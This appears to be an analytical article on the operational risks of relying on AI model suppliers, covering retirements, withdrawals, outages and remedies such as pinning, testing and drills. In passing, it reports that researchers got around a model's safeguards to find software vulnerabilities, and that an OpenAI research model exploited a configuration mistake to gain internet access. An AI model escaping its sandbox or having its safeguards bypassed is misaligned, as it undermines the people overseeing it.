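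OpenAI gave customers a month's notice that it would retire GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August, and told them to update their workspace defaults, saved settings, managed configurations, custom agents and scheduled tasks. Scheduled tasks are probably the easiest to forget, because nobody chooses a model when they run. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.4 Retires on 31 August*, counts this as the third round of Codex retirements that year. He says each round caught teams that had written a model's name into automated pipelines or settings on individual developers' machines, but he doesn't say how many teams.

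API customers tend to get longer notice before a model is shut down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a July 2026 notice for audio models that would be shut down the following January. OpenAI says a model stops accepting requests through the standard API on its shutdown date.

A developer can usually choose between a dated name, which refers to one fixed version of a model, and an undated name, which the supplier can switch to a different version. OpenAI scheduled its August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini to shut down on 11 December 2026. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks whether the undated name will still work after that date, and which model it will reach. The dated name is the better choice for work on live systems, because a shutdown on a known date is only inconvenient, while an agent whose behaviour changes unexpectedly may do some damage before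 anybody finds out why.

### Withdrawals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to switch it off three days later because of a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

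The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, as Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) also reported.

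But Fable 5 came back with a stricter safety classifier, which Anthropic admits flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. A company that resumed work with Fable 5 on 1 July would therefore have been using a slightly different system from the one it had tested. This matters for operations because safeguards had already wrongly flagged some agents' work as hacking in Fu and colleagues' repair trials.

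Few companies can have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days. The disruption would have been far greater if the government had withdrawn a model that had been running their systems for a year.

A commercial dispute can have the same effect. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor because SpaceX had bought Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, and that the contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to cut off access on 12 November, giving developers 76 days' notice, and said Cursor would get none of its future models.

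On the day of the planned cutoff, OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds its newer ones, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Developers who had moved to another tool in the autumn hadn't needed to, but they couldn't have known that. They had no part in the dispute, and the notice they got depended on a contract between other companies.

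An AI developer can also withdraw a model from its own staff. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration mistake to gain limited internet access, and the company suspended training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models with tools. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then OpenAI had tightened its controls and barred internet access during frontier-model training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, but other press reports give 20 September, which fits the length of the pause.

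### How much downtime a model adds

Suppose a company has an internal service that works 99.9 per cent of the time by itself, and redesigns it so that it also needs a model that is available 99.5 per cent of the time. If the two fail independently, the service works only when both do:

0.999 × 0.995 = 0.994, or 99.4 per cent

In a 30-day month of 720 hours, the company now loses about 4.3 hours instead of 0.7. A second model with the same availability would almost eliminate the extra downtime, provided the two models share nothing that can fail. Both would then be down at once for only 0.005 × 0.005 of the month, or about a minute.

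Models often share a dependency. In the last row of the table, they share a network that is down for 0.1 per cent of the month, and this outage accounts for a fifth of each model's downtime.

| Arrangement | Available | Hours lost in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The service without a model | 99.90% | 0.72 |
| With one model | 99.40% | 4.32 |
| With two independent models | 99.90% | 0.74 |
| With two models that share a network | 99.80% | 1.45 |

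The shared network roughly doubles the loss compared with two independent models. Switching also takes time. If the first model fails three times a month and the harness needs ten minutes to detect each failure and switch, the company loses another half hour a month.

These availability figures are invented, and a supplier's actual availability can be much lower in some months. A customer who got errors throughout OpenAI's disruptions on 23 and 25 July would have lost about 8 hours of service, or 1.1 per cent of the month, although most customers probably lost less.

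The calculation also assumes that the service always needs the model. An agent that only investigates incidents can be down for hours without harm if no incident occurs in that time. If its outages are independent of the company's own, it will be unavailable for about one incident in 200. But if a tenth of the company's incidents begin with a fault at a cloud provider that also takes the model down, the agent will be unavailable for about one incident in ten, and those incidents are likely to be large.

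### Repairing Claude without Claude

Anthropic's reliability engineers have this problem in an extreme form, because they use Claude to repair Claude. One of them, Alex Palcuie, began consulting Claude before his monitoring dashboards in about January 2026. When Claude goes down, he has to work without it. QCon London's *Alex Palcuie* calls this task "unenviable". Palcuie says Claude is down more often than anyone at the company would like, and he had to deal with an incident while at the conference where he spoke.

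A partial failure is less of a problem than a total one. On New Year's Eve, Claude still worked well enough to investigate its own errors. In a total failure, Claude can't help, and engineers who are out of practice at debugging by hand would face their worst incident without their usual tool. Palcuie's habit of reading logs by hand may be useful in that case.

OpenAI could have the same difficulty. Its staff do most of their work through Codex, and in July the faulty configuration disrupted Codex logins along with everything else. OpenAI's report doesn't say whether its engineers could still use Codex to fix the fault.

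Other companies can create a circular dependence by accident. An online shop may run on the same cloud as its agent's model, so one fault disables both. Staff may not know where the runbooks are because they always ask the agent, or the agent's account may be the only one that can restart an old service. A company can avoid these problems by keeping copies of its runbooks and a set of emergency credentials on separate infrastructure. Anthropic could also keep another supplier's model ready in case Claude fails, but it would have to show a competitor how its systems work.

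### Which remedies help

No single remedy works for all four problems.

| Remedy | Outage | Fall in quality | Retirement | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions of the model and harness | No help | Prevents some | Makes the date predictable | No help |
| Regular tests | No help | May detect it | Show whether the replacement is good enough | Show whether the fallback is good enough |
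| A second supplier | Helps, unless both share the fault | Gives the company somewhere to switch | Helps | Helps, unless one order covers both |
| Manual procedures | Help | Help once somebody notices | Rarely needed | Help |

Fixing a version, often called pinning, is easy. In Codex it takes one line in a settings file, as OpenAI's *Codex Models* explains. Most of the work is keeping a list of every place where the line appears, and Vaughan's account suggests that many teams pin models without one. Pinning the model alone wouldn't have prevented Claude Code's problems in the spring, because the model hadn't changed. A company that also set the reasoning effort itself could have avoided the lower default. But pinning the harness also preserves its bugs, so anyone who had pinned a version with the reasoning bug would still have had the bug after 10 April.

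Tests cost more. At the $3.28 per incident that GPT-6 Astra averaged in Fu and colleagues' trials, 300 cases would cost about $1,000 and 1,800 would cost about $5,900. A company could run a small set every night and the full set before each planned change. Nightly tests matter because a supplier may make a change without announcing it, or even knowing it has. Google already tests its operations agents every night. Since the spring, Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it edits Claude Code's standing instructions, and to release risky changes gradually. Anthropic's tests may not resemble a customer's work, however.

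When a model is retired, some of the evidence that justified the agent's authority also stops applying. A company that follows Google's policy of expanding authority gradually should return a replacement model to L2 until it has proved reliable at each kind of action. An agent that handles 250 incidents a month won't handle 300 of any one kind during a month's notice, so the company needs recorded incidents to replay as tests.

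A second supplier is the most expensive technical remedy, because the company has to negotiate another contract, share internal data with another business and test everything twice. The fallback model may also be good at different repairs from the main one, as Fu and colleagues found in trials of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It would be sensible to let the fallback investigate and propose repairs, but not carry them out alone until it has passed the same tests as the main model.

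Buying the same model through two clouds is easier, but it wouldn't have helped with Fable 5, which Anthropic suspended everywhere. Switching to an older Anthropic model would have helped, because the order didn't cover the company's other models. A company that fears a wider order could keep an open-weight model, which it can download and run on its own machines. That model would probably be less capable, and it would need hardware that sits idle most of the time.

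There is some evidence that companies can switch suppliers, but less evidence that they have practised doing so. Codex can run on other suppliers' models if those models support the right interface, and Grok Build offers models from several companies. Somarouthu's team at Amazon uses models from three providers, but he doesn't describe switching between them during an outage.

Manual procedures are the last resort, and for many companies they won't cover the full workload. Without Codex, an engineer on Tang's team at OpenAI might finish three fixes a day instead of about a hundred. A company therefore has to decide in advance which jobs people will do by hand and which will wait, and tell the colleagues affected by the delays.

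Drills take comparatively little staff time. Four engineers spending two hours on one every quarter would use 32 working hours a year. The company could block the agent's access to the model on a quiet afternoon, simulate an incident, and time how long people take to find the logs, the runbook and a working set of credentials. In a harder drill, it would replace the model with a weaker one in a test environment without telling staff, and measure how long they take to notice.

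Public evidence of such drills is scarce. After the July outage, OpenAI promised to practise recovering from the loss of a region. That tests whether its systems can move traffic elsewhere, but not whether its staff can work without a model. Its 11-day pause was closer to a real trial, although less capable models may have remained available. In the statements reported by The Tribune and NDTV, OpenAI discussed the pause as a security matter and didn't describe how employees managed.
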